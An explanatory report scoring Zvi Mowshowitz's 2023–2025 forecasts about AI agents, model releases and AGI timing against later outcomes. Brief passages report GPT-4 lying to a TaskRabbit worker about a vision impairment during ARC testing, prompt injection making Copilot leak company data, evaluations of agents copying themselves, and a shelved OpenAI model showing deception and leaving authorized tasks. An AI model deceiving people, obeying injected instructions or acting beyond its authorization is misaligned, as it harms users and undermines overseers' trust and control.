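# Zvi Mowshowitz's forecasts of AI progress and AGI timing, 2023–2025, and how they turned out

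## Who Mowshowitz is, how he forecasts, and how the forecasts are scored

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He previously played Magic: The Gathering professionally, bet on sports, founded a medical research start-up and traded at Jane Street Capital, as he told Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems. In February 2020 he began posting about COVID-19, and the posts became a weekly update that hundreds of people relied on. As the pandemic wound down, he joked that he should write weekly AI posts instead, and his readers held him to it. *AI #1*, from February 2023, grew out of his open browser tabs about the erratic chatbot that Microsoft had just added to Bing. The series has appeared weekly since and, by his own account, reaches people at the major AI labs and in national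 security. His forecasts carry some extra weight with readers because he used to price uncertain events for a living. He also told McKenzie that he had worried about AI as a threat to human existence since about 2007, so he is not a neutral observer.

### How the forecasts appear

Mowshowitz usually publishes five posts a week. His weekly AI update opens with what language models can and cannot do for ordinary users, which he calls "mundane utility", then covers harms, new products and the argument over catastrophic risk. The updates are long, and the outline of a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, mentions more than 10,000 words a week. Much of the text is quotation, with Mowshowitz's comments in between. His forecasts tend to appear in those comments, sometimes in half a sentence, and he seldom attaches a probability or a deadline.

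Mowshowitz's April 2023 post *On AutoGPT* shows this habit most clearly. AutoGPT was a program that wrapped OpenAI's model GPT-4 in ordinary code so that it could pursue a goal by itself. The post closed with more than twenty paragraphs of predictions about such programs. None contains a percentage, and only two tie an event to a calendar year. Mowshowitz apologized for mostly leaving out units of time, because he could not tell when to think in "weeks versus months versus years". He then offered one rough guess, ending in a question mark, that the programs would start to matter economically once they ran on something like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that took a long time to arrive. He also expected to change his mind on much of the list by the end of May.

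Like many of his forecasts, that guess uses model names instead of dates. This is a natural way to think about AI, since a better model changes what everything around it can do, but it makes the forecasts awkward to score. OpenAI decides what to call GPT-5 and when to use the name, so a forecast about "GPT-5 versions" of a product depends partly on a marketing decision. Vaguer phrases are even harder to score. Two of the April predictions hold "for a good while", and Mowshowitz never said whether that meant six months or five years.

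### The scoring rules

Only Mowshowitz's own words count as his forecasts, not those of people he quotes or readers in the comments. The most distant dates in his AutoGPT post, for example, come from the writer Sarah Constantin, who argued that a dangerous, goal-driven AGI would not arrive in the 2020s and probably not in the 2030s. Mowshowitz praised her essay but disagreed with it, and someone searching the post for dates might well credit him with her timeline. His quotations are also imperfect evidence of what other people wrote, because he condenses and reformats them, usually without marking the change.

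People also cite forecasts they don't necessarily share. *2023 in AI predictions*, a list on the rationalist forum LessWrong, sorts public statements from that year by the date they fall due. Its compiler warns that people who refer to somebody else's prediction may only seem to agree with it, and includes such cases for completeness. The list places under October 2028 a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that everyone had gone from 30–50 years to 3–5 years, although Russell was describing how other people's views had changed.

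Someone complained that the same list leaned toward people who expected AGI soon. The compiler replied that those statements stood out more because long timelines were the default. A collection of Mowshowitz's forecasts could be skewed in the same way, because a vivid guess about next year is easier to remember than a paragraph predicting that not much will happen. This report therefore gives forecasts of disappointment and delay the same weight as forecasts of progress.

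To be scored, a forecast must have been published on a known date before the event, make a claim about AI capability or timing, and have an observable outcome. Most of what Mowshowitz writes about a new model describes what the model already does, and those descriptions don't count as forecasts. A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition held. For example, if he expected something to follow from a model that no company built, that forecast doesn't count for or against him.

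There are five verdicts:

- **Right:** the event happened as he described it, within whatever time he allowed.
- **Partly right:** some of a compound claim came true, or the event came but clearly off his schedule.
- **Wrong:** the time ran out, or events plainly went the other way.
- **Still open:** the time he allowed runs past December 5, 2026.
- **Too vague to score:** no observation could settle the matter.

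These verdicts are biased toward success because a forecast without a deadline can come true but never definitely fail. "Agents will become useful," for example, could still come true decades from now. A run of successes on undated forecasts is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same run on dated ones, and Mowshowitz made far more undated forecasts than dated ones.

### The Brier score, and why it does not work here

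Forecasters who give probabilities can have something better than verdicts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasters that would not tempt them to shade their forecasts. Under the systems of the day, a forecaster could sometimes do better by studying the scoring rule than by studying the weather. In its usual modern form, the Brier score for a yes-or-no event is

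(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In April 2021 Mowshowitz gave an 80% chance that the Tokyo Olympics would take place on schedule. They did, so he scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Had they not, he would have scored 0.64. Saying 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

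The squaring is what keeps forecasters honest. Suppose somebody believes an event has probability q but announces p. The score that person should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. The other term reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the score on average.

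Mowshowitz made the Olympics forecast as part of an exercise in which he adjusted the published predictions of another blogger, Scott Alexander. Alexander gave the outcome in *Grading My 2021 Predictions*. A LessWrong user, Simon M, had compared the two men with prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. Over 19 questions, the markets did best, with an average Brier score of 0.14, followed by Mowshowitz with 0.16 and Alexander with 0.20.

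That result is respectable, but it gives little reason to trust or distrust him on AI. Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's numbers before choosing his own, and there were only 19 questions, none about AI. Simon M also had to infer some of the probabilities from Mowshowitz's comments, and Mowshowitz objected to several of the inferences. If his comments were ambiguous even in an exercise about probabilities, we can't expect to recover a probability from a passing remark about GPT-5.

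The main obstacle to calculating a Brier score for Mowshowitz's AI forecasts is that most of them use words such as "likely" or "I expect" instead of numerical probabilities. A scorer could treat "likely" as 70%, but the result would then depend as much on that choice as on Mowshowitz's judgment. The score also requires an outcome, and a forecast that something will happen can't be marked false if it has no deadline. The numerical probabilities he did state are too few for an average score to mean much.

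The forecasts are also too closely related. Mowshowitz called his own COVID forecasts for 2021 a disaster, because the Delta and Omicron variants invalidated the model behind all of them. AI forecasts are at least as vulnerable to this. Someone's judgment of the pace of progress in one month will determine whether a dozen seemingly separate forecasts are right, so one lucky judgment can make a forecaster look very skilled.

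### Terms

**AGI**, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary enough to change a forecast by decades. In the LessWrong list, the physicist Max Tegmark points to forecasts of three years until "weak AGI", while the economist Robin Hanson expects centuries to pass before AI eclipses humans at almost all tasks. They disagree about AI, but they are also discussing different milestones. A **timeline** is a person's expectation of when AGI, AI far beyond people, or an AI-driven transformation of the world will arrive. It can be a single median year or an entire scenario, such as AI 2027, published in 2025.

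An **agent** is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. GPT-4 by itself only responded to prompts. AutoGPT turned it into a crude agent by having it write, prioritize and carry out its own list of tasks, with access to the internet and external memory. The software surrounding the model is called **scaffolding**. The distinction between model and scaffolding matters for scoring because a forecast about agents can come true through improvements in either or both, and Mowshowitz expected both to improve.

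A **reasoning model** is a language model, such as OpenAI's o1 or o3, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, so the model learns to repeat what produced them.

**Time horizon** is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, though people often misread the horizon as the time the model spends working.

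Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. People with the relevant skills do the tasks against the clock. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, in most cases inside METR's own scaffolding. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here a reflects how capable the model is, and b reflects how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the exponent is zero, so t = e^(a/b). For 80% success the odds must be four to one, so t = e^((a − log 4)/b), which is always shorter. The two horizons can differ greatly, and we can infer little about one from a forecast of the other.

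*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, put o3's 50% horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. People arguing about timelines cite these numbers most often, but the numbers are less precise than they look. According to METR (2026), the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5. At one doubling every seven months, a factor of two is seven months of progress, so the measure can show that AI has advanced a lot but not whether someone's timeline was off by a few months.

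A model's horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models interpret images poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A shortage of hard tasks also limits the measurements. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

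### Release dates

The models below are the ones against which most of Mowshowitz's forecasts have to stand.

| Model | Developer | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | Release |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google | December 6, 2023 | Launch; the largest version, Ultra, followed on February 8, 2024 |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | March 4, 2024 | Release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | Release; an upgrade under the same name followed on October 22 |
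| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | Release |
| o3 | OpenAI | December 20, 2024 | Announcement, with test results |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 25, 2025 | Release of an experimental version |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | Release |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 22, 2025 | Release |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | Release |
| Gemini 3 | Google | November 18, 2025 | Release of Gemini 3 Pro |
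| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 24, 2025 | Release |

o3 appears twice because almost four months separated its announcement from its release. Forecasts from that interval had OpenAI's test results to go on but no public experience of the model. A prediction about o3's usefulness could still fail in April, even though its headline scores had been public since December.

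## GPT-4 and the predictions about AI agents, 2023

### What he made of GPT-4

In *AI #4*, published about a week after GPT-4's release in March 2023, Mowshowitz mostly described what the model already did, with two long lists of successes and failures from other people's experiments. GPT-4 could recognize a false mathematical statement and decline to prove it, where GPT-3.5 would supply a false proof. It got an A on the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm, up from ChatGPT's D. But it struggled to find the third word in a sentence or write a poem that didn't rhyme. One tester reported that it solved ten out of ten programming contest problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that the older answers were in its training data. In his own writing, Mowshowitz had so far found ChatGPT useful only for looking things up.

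Mowshowitz expected more from the products around the model. Microsoft and Google had both just announced AI assistants inside their office software, and he thought people were underrating this, because you have to explain far less to an assistant that already has your email and documents than to one in a separate chat window. Later in March, OpenAI announced plugins, which let GPT-4 browse the web, run code and use services such as Expedia and Wolfram. In *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, he called the practical impact huge, although the model's underlying capabilities hadn't changed.

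He was partly right about plugins. By June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that they lacked product-market fit. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* that he used browsing and code execution every day but had not kept using any outside developer's plugin. OpenAI withdrew plugins in 2024 and kept browsing and code execution.

Mowshowitz gave no date for GPT-5, but he doubted that adding compute alone would bring much more progress. He took as a sign of this the flattening curve in an OpenAI chart of performance against compute, where each mark on the horizontal axis stood for 100 times more compute. The chart was weak evidence because it measured how well models predicted text, and a small improvement in prediction can bring a large gain in what a model can do. The claim is also too vague to score, since developers changed their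 training methods as well as adding compute.

In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time (Slashdot, *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*, 2023). Mowshowitz welcomed this in *AI #8* as something close to a voluntary pause. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, almost two years and five months after GPT-4.

The AI entrepreneur Richard Socher predicted that open models would be as strong as GPT-4 by the end of 2023. In March 2023, Mowshowitz called this a "reasonably big underdog", and he was right, since such models didn't arrive until 2024. That December, Willison ran one of them, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on a laptop and judged it "genuinely GPT-4 class".

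### His AGI timeline that spring

Mowshowitz gave no date for AGI in *AI #4*, but he responded to the writer Ben Landau-Taylor, who had argued that claims of AGI within 5–10 years rested on little more than intuition. Mowshowitz mostly agreed, writing that calling this timescale probable seemed unjustified, though anyone who thought it impossible was not paying attention. If "probable" means more likely than not, he gave AGI by 2028–2033 a real chance, but less than 50%. He didn't define AGI in that passage, though elsewhere in the post he ridiculed the idea that a human-level AI with every human skill, which people could copy at will, wouldn't count as AGI. The forecast is still open, and even AGI in 2030 would be only mild evidence against it.

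His other statement, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, also from early 2023, was vaguer. He described his timeline as "substantially longer and less confident" than that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who would be very surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2050. Mowshowitz also thought it plausible that AI would top out at a level "not that much more powerful" than the systems of the day. Progress since then has ruled that out, but he had offered it as one possibility among several.

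These were cautious views for someone so worried about AI, although expectations had already shifted. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years. A reader made a more dramatic statement the same month in a comment on *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, lowering their guess from "10–15 years" to "a few years" and then saying they had no idea.

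### How AutoGPT worked, and why it accomplished nothing

AutoGPT was the work of a game designer, Toran Bruce Richards. A venture capitalist had built a similar program by asking GPT-4 to write the code. Both rely on a loop:

1. The user states a goal in ordinary language.
2. GPT-4 writes a list of tasks that might achieve it.
3. GPT-4 ranks the tasks.
4. GPT-4 attempts the top task, browsing the web or using other tools where necessary.
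5. The program stores the result in a memory outside the model, because GPT-4 can only take in a limited amount of text at once.
6. GPT-4 reads back the relevant records, judges how things are going, adds or corrects tasks, and returns to step 3.

An agent breaks a task that is too big to do directly into smaller ones until GPT-4 can manage each piece. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, had already run the model in a simpler loop to test whether it could make money and copy itself onto other computers. It could not, but it persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment.

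Mowshowitz first responded to such a program with dread, writing in *AI #5*, "There will be an agent. There will be a goal." By April he had decided the experiments were a good thing. He reasoned that people were certain to turn models into agents eventually, so it was safer to start with weak models and watch the agents improve gradually than to discover all at once what a strong model could do.

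Mowshowitz wrote that AutoGPT had by then accomplished "nothing, absolutely nothing," though he softened this slightly by acknowledging that some people found it handy for market research. Otherwise, he said, it got distracted, went round in circles and left work half-finished, and most of the successes people reported were things GPT-4 or Bing could do without it. He found the lack of boasting online especially telling, given how many people were trying the program.

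Much of the failure came from errors compounding over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. A model can therefore seem impressive in conversation and still be useless as an agent. GPT-4 was also poor at planning. *AI #8* reports a test by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati in which the model solved about 30% of simple block-stacking puzzles, but only 3% when he replaced the names of things with unrelated words. Mowshowitz replied that people would also do much worse on the renamed version.

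People disagreed about whether better scaffolding could fix this. Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, found that AutoGPT did well on simple, well-defined tasks but was unreliable most of the time on harder ones. He attributed the unreliability to GPT-4 and doubted that anyone could fix it without training the model further. Mowshowitz conceded that the "core engine" might not be good enough, but thought it was far too early to give up on wrappers because people had tried only basic things. His disagreement with Constantin, discussed below, centers on the same question.

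### The April 2023 list, scored

The table covers the predictions in *On AutoGPT* with the clearest outcomes, plus one of those that hold "for a good while".

| Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In the short term agents stay severely limited and overhyped, without a string of major incidents or accomplishments | AutoGPT remained an experiment throughout 2023 | Right |
| Important economic impact begins with a GPT-4.5-class model, or in about a year if that takes long | Little impact by April 2024; substantial revenue in 2025, the year of GPT-4.5 | Partly right |
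| The best early agents do bounded tasks with known methods | Customer service and coding came first | Right |
| Microsoft's Copilot and Google's equivalent have a big impact and overshadow agents | More widely used than agents at first, but with a modest impact | Partly right |
| A human stays in the loop in those products "for a good while" | He set no length of time | Too vague to score |
| Prompt injection becomes a major problem | It did, and developers have not solved it | Right |
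| Agents built on GPT-5 are much more robust | They were | Right |
| Evaluators find things once thought disqualifying, and developers add safeguards and release anyway | Close to what happened in 2025; OpenAI shelved a model in 2026 | Partly right |
| Agents that nobody can shut down are loose on the internet by the end of 2023 | No known case | Wrong |
| Early game worlds of AI characters appear within a few months | Two were available by August 2023 | Right |
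| A popular one follows within the year, and lots in 2024 | None became popular in that time | Wrong |
| These worlds become the best-known use of virtual reality and greatly increase its popularity | Neither happened | Wrong |

Mowshowitz predicted the direction of change much better than its timing. Four of the five claims marked right have no firm deadline, and three of those describe problems or trends already visible in April 2023. When he gave a timeframe, he usually expected things too soon.

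A year after the post, agents still mattered little to the economy. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent, and reported that it resolved about 14% of the real software issues in a test. The underlying models had not improved much either. That month Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, joked that the year since GPT-4 would be the slowest for AI progress "for quite some time to come", a remark Willison reposted.

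The model-based half of the guess held up better. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, three days after Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a coding agent that reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by November. The match was partly luck, because Claude Code ran on a model that Anthropic had trained to reason, and GPT-4.5 never became an important model for agents.

The payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month. Like customer service, coding suits agents because the tasks are bounded, and software tests show whether the result works. Mowshowitz had expected this kind of automation, in which an agent works through options that a person would otherwise manage by hand.

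Microsoft began selling Copilot, its office assistant, to large companies in November 2023 at $30 per user a month. Few people were using agents then, so Copilot did overshadow them in that limited sense. But in January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, only about 3% of its commercial Microsoft 365 customers. ChatGPT, which Mowshowitz's prediction left out, had a far greater effect on how people used AI.

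In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack is hard to prevent because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Mowshowitz deserves only modest credit for foreseeing the problem, since OpenAI's own testers had already reported prompt injection through plugins in March 2023. He also thought that anyone who let such a system read their email would very probably regret it, but there is no good evidence of that.

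METR put GPT-4's 50% time horizon at about five minutes and GPT-5's at more than two hours. In 2025, Willison noticed that leading models had become competent at writing prompts for themselves and for each other, which Claude Code relies on when it hands work to sub-agents. AutoGPT tended to fail at that kind of delegation in 2023. Mowshowitz also said GPT-5 agents would be "a lot scarier", which is a subjective judgment.

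Mowshowitz thought that if ARC tested a GPT-5-level model, it would most likely find something everyone had once considered disqualifying, and the developer would then announce safeguards, change the criteria and release the model anyway. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology and chemistry when it released GPT-5 that August.

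That is close to his forecast, but the companies' own tests raised these concerns. METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes METR examined. The companies had said since late 2023 that models at this level would need stronger safeguards. They had not said they would withhold such models, so releasing them with safeguards was consistent with their policies. However, shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the model from theft by sophisticated insiders.

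OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against Mowshowitz's forecast, which gave little reason to expect that test results would stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the model's planned October release because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. But this came more than a year after GPT-5, the level of model he was writing about, and OpenAI released a successor in November. One shelved model shows that the pattern he described is not inevitable, but it doesn't outweigh the releases of 2025.

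**Agents beyond shutdown.** Mowshowitz was right that people would try reckless things with agents, since someone had already told one called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. People could still turn the agents off, however. AutoGPT ran on a user's computer and called GPT-4 through an OpenAI account, so either the user or OpenAI could stop it. ARC's evaluators also tested agents in 2023 on tasks relevant to surviving and copying themselves online, and the agents completed only the easiest. An agent could in principle have escaped unnoticed, but Mowshowitz expected attentive people to see it happen.

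**Game worlds.** This prediction came from an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Google, who filled a small virtual town with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character had an identity and a memory, and could reflect on events and plan its day. In August 2023 the researchers released their code, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released a kit for building similar towns. No popular game followed within the year. The life simulator *inZOI*, which sold a million copies in its first week in March 2025, offered characters driven by a language model only as an experimental option. Virtual reality didn't get the predicted boost either. Counterpoint Research found that headset shipments fell in 2024 for the third year in a row.

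### The disagreement with Sarah Constantin

Constantin agreed that a powerful, goal-driven AGI was physically possible, that it would threaten human existence, and that people would probably be unable to stop it, but she didn't expect anyone to build one soon. A LessWrong link post, *Sarah Constantin: "Why I am Not An AI Doomer"*, gives the three things she thought such an AI would need: an adequate world model, an understanding of cause and effect, and goals that survive changes in how it understands the world. For example, parents who learn about germs still want healthy children but pursue that goal by different means. Constantin thought nobody was close to building an AI that could do this.

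She also distinguished two ways people work. Much of the time we carry out familiar routines on autopilot, but occasionally we stop, examine the situation and find a new approach. Mowshowitz agreed and thought the distinction was important. In her view, an AutoGPT-style program might automate a lot of autopilot work, which could be very valuable, without becoming an agent that could threaten humanity.

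Mowshowitz disagreed with Constantin about how hard it would be to develop what AI agents still lacked. He expected an understanding of causality to come with better world models, because he couldn't see how a world model could work without it. He expected robust goals to come from wrappers. AutoGPT lacked such goals, and he thought this might be fatal to it, but he expected "the whole internet tinkering at this for years" to find a solution at least as good as what people have. Constantin thought the financial incentive to solve these problems was not especially strong. Mowshowitz was even more confident in disagreeing with her about this. He thought agents were obviously the next great commercial opportunity, and that if they never arrived, it would be because the problem was too hard, not because nobody had tried.

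Some of the post's LessWrong readers had a different objection. One wrote that a delay of a decade or two was no reason to stop worrying if she was right that a dangerous AGI would be nearly impossible to control. Mowshowitz similarly argued that her forecast allowed little time.

Mowshowitz was clearly right about incentives. AI companies have spent heavily on agents, and customers pay for them. His account of how agents would improve looks weaker. Princeton researchers showed in 2024 how much scaffolding could help. Their SWE-agent gave GPT-4 Turbo better tools for searching and editing code, and it fixed 12.5% of the real bugs in a standard test, where earlier systems without an interactive loop had managed 3.8%. A year later, the same group built an agent of about 100 lines of code that used newer models and fixed around 65% of the bugs in a cleaner version of the test. The two versions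 of the test are not directly comparable, but the results improved greatly even though the scaffolding had become simpler. Most of the gain came from developers training the models to do this kind of work, as Fan's diagnosis implied.

Two years later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Timelines June 2025* that large companies had not transformed their work with language models because it was "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor" out of them. He attributed this to missing abilities, above all continual learning, meaning getting better at a job by doing it. Continual learning isn't one of Constantin's three requirements, but Patel's argument supports her broader view that useful models can lack something fundamental.

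Later agents have made the autopilot comparison harder to defend. By late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, which is hard to describe as following a familiar routine. Her forecast is still unsettled, because it concerned an AGI that pursues its own goals robustly enough to threaten humanity, and the 2020s have three years left. Mowshowitz never gave a competing date, so his position is too vague to score.

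## Gemini, Claude 3, o1 and o3, December 2023 to April 2025

Over the next year and a half, Mowshowitz's checkable forecasts were mostly about the race between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and about when someone would build a model clearly better than GPT-4. People usually judged the race by Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. These ratings measure what voters like, and Mowshowitz often thought the voters underrated Claude, but they can be used to check his forecasts against a standard he didn't choose himself.

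### Who would lead

When Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, it published scores in which the largest version, Ultra, beat GPT-4 on most tests. The next day, in *Gemini 1.0*, Mowshowitz averaged the scores on the tests that also had a result for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 averaged 61, GPT-4 79.05 and Ultra 80.1. He counted the gap of about 18 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as half a version, which made Ultra's lead of about one point equal to about 0.03 of a version. He rated Ultra 4.03, then raised that to 4.1 because gains are harder near the top of a test.

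Mowshowitz still expected GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's updated GPT-4, to lead the rankings for practical work with text, and he was right. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* found that Ultra lagged behind GPT-4 Turbo in several ways, and OpenAI kept first place on Chatbot Arena until late March 2024. He was also right to expect rapid growth in Gemini's context length, the amount of text it could take in at once, from 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Ten weeks later Google announced Gemini 1.5, which could handle a million.

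Gemini 1.5 made Mowshowitz much more optimistic about Google. In *The One and a Half Gemini*, from February 2024, he wrote that the company would "soon have an advantage, at least until GPT-5 shows up". Three months later, in *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, he placed Gemini 1.5 Pro's Arena rating midway between those of Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4o. An experimental Gemini briefly took first place that August, but Google had no clear lead until Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The forecast was partly right, since Google took the lead before GPT-5 came out, but it took 13 months, which is longer than "soon" suggests.

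Anthropic was the first to overtake OpenAI. In *On Claude 3.0*, published on March 6, 2024, Mowshowitz inferred from Anthropic's own ratings of its mid-sized model that the larger Opus should score above GPT-4 on the Arena. It did so three weeks later (Willison, 2024, *The king is dead*). Mowshowitz also wrote that OpenAI was now under much more pressure to release GPT-5 quickly, or at least something like GPT-4.5. That claim is too vague to score, because a company can be under pressure and still take 17 months, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

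He made more forecasts that June in *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, after Anthropic's new mid-sized model had become his favorite. He correctly expected that nobody but Google or OpenAI would threaten it any time soon. The most serious outside challenge came seven months later, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also thought Google could plausibly take the top spot before GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Opus came out, but called it the underdog. That forecast was wrong, because by his own account Google had the strongest model in March 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and Anthropic never released that Opus. Four months before the Sonnet post, he had expected Google to lead until GPT-5, so his record on Google's rise is mixed.

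The third forecast was that OpenAI would not improve its models' "core intelligence" much before it finished the model it was then training, which it hoped would be GPT-5. OpenAI released o1-preview less than three months later.

### Whether progress was slowing

o1-preview was the first reasoning model that the public could use. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. Mowshowitz had heard a great deal of hype, and in *GPT-o1* he wrote that the model fell short of his median expectation. He didn't consider it a GPT-5-level model. In his view it had about the same underlying intelligence as GPT-4o, which he called "raw G", but could now reason at length before answering. A real increase in raw G would need "GPT-5 or similar".

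No test measures raw G, so that claim is too vague to score. The figures in Epoch AI's *o1-preview* show why people disagreed about the model. o1-preview solved 82% of the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 51% for GPT-4o. But on Epoch's index, which combines many tests, it scored 134, against 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 128 for GPT-4o.

If o1 was just GPT-4o with more time to think, the June forecast about OpenAI survived it, but o3 proved the forecast wrong.

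By December, OpenAI had announced o3, a far more capable model, without waiting for GPT-5. The large model it had been training apparently became GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people. Mowshowitz had expected the next big gain to come from a bigger model, but it came from a new way of training.

Two other forecasts in the o1 post were right. He thought people would soon be able to add o1's kind of reasoning to almost any model. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its method along with its reasoning model R1, and used R1's answers to teach smaller open models to reason. He also expected a reasoning version of GPT-5 soon after GPT-5 itself, and OpenAI included one at launch.

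In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok 3 and the cost of running o3 had made it more plausible by early 2025 that progress was stalling. He changed his mind after Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led Chatbot Arena by 40 points. Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI* described it as topping other independent evaluations too. Mowshowitz concluded that releases and improvements would continue. They did, but he gave no rate of improvement, so almost any further progress would have made him right.

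### What OpenAI announced in December 2024

OpenAI presented o3 on the Friday before Christmas, at the end of twelve days of announcements. Mowshowitz had expected something like a price drop. He mentioned this only afterwards, so it can't be scored as a forecast, but it shows the results surprised him.

Three tests got most of the attention:

- **FrontierMath** is Epoch AI's set of original, unpublished mathematics problems, ranging from olympiad level to research level, with answers that a computer can check.
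- **ARC-AGI** shows a few pairs of colored grids and asks for the rule that turns one into the other. Its designers wanted puzzles that are easy for people and that a model can't solve from memory.
- **SWE-bench Verified** asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, then runs the project's tests on the result.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse on all three when outsiders tested it.

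| Test | o3 as announced | Released o3, outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25%, against a previous best of 2% | About 10% |
| ARC-AGI | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | About 58% with a very simple agent |

These columns differ in more than who ran the tests. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one in the December ARC-AGI results. Epoch used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI may have used better scaffolding or more computing power. On SWE-bench, OpenAI's own figure for the released model was 69.1%, so the simple agent probably accounts for most of that gap. But in December people were reacting to scores that no model they could use would match for months.

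Mowshowitz was more careful about ARC-AGI than about FrontierMath. He pointed out that OpenAI had far exceeded the competition's computing limit, spending about $20 a puzzle for the lower score and more than $1,000 for the higher one. He also took seriously the researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar's argument that o3 might have done well partly because it could keep track of a whole grid, which would be a smaller advance than a leap in reasoning. Bober-Irizar had found that models fail on larger grids even when the rule is no harder. Other critics objected that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. Mowshowitz dismissed this objection because that was only about 300 examples and people practice for tests too.

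He raised no similar doubts about the FrontierMath score. OpenAI had paid Epoch to build the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had not disclosed the funding or the access before the o3 announcement.

### His forecasts about o3

Mowshowitz inferred from OpenAI's schedule for outside safety testing that the full o3 would not arrive in January and that the smaller o3-mini would come first. He was right, though Altman had already said that o3-mini would come around the end of January and o3 shortly after. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025. It released o3 on April 16 (Willison, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, 2025). Mowshowitz also expected o3 to get cheaper, and OpenAI cut its price by 80% in June 2025.

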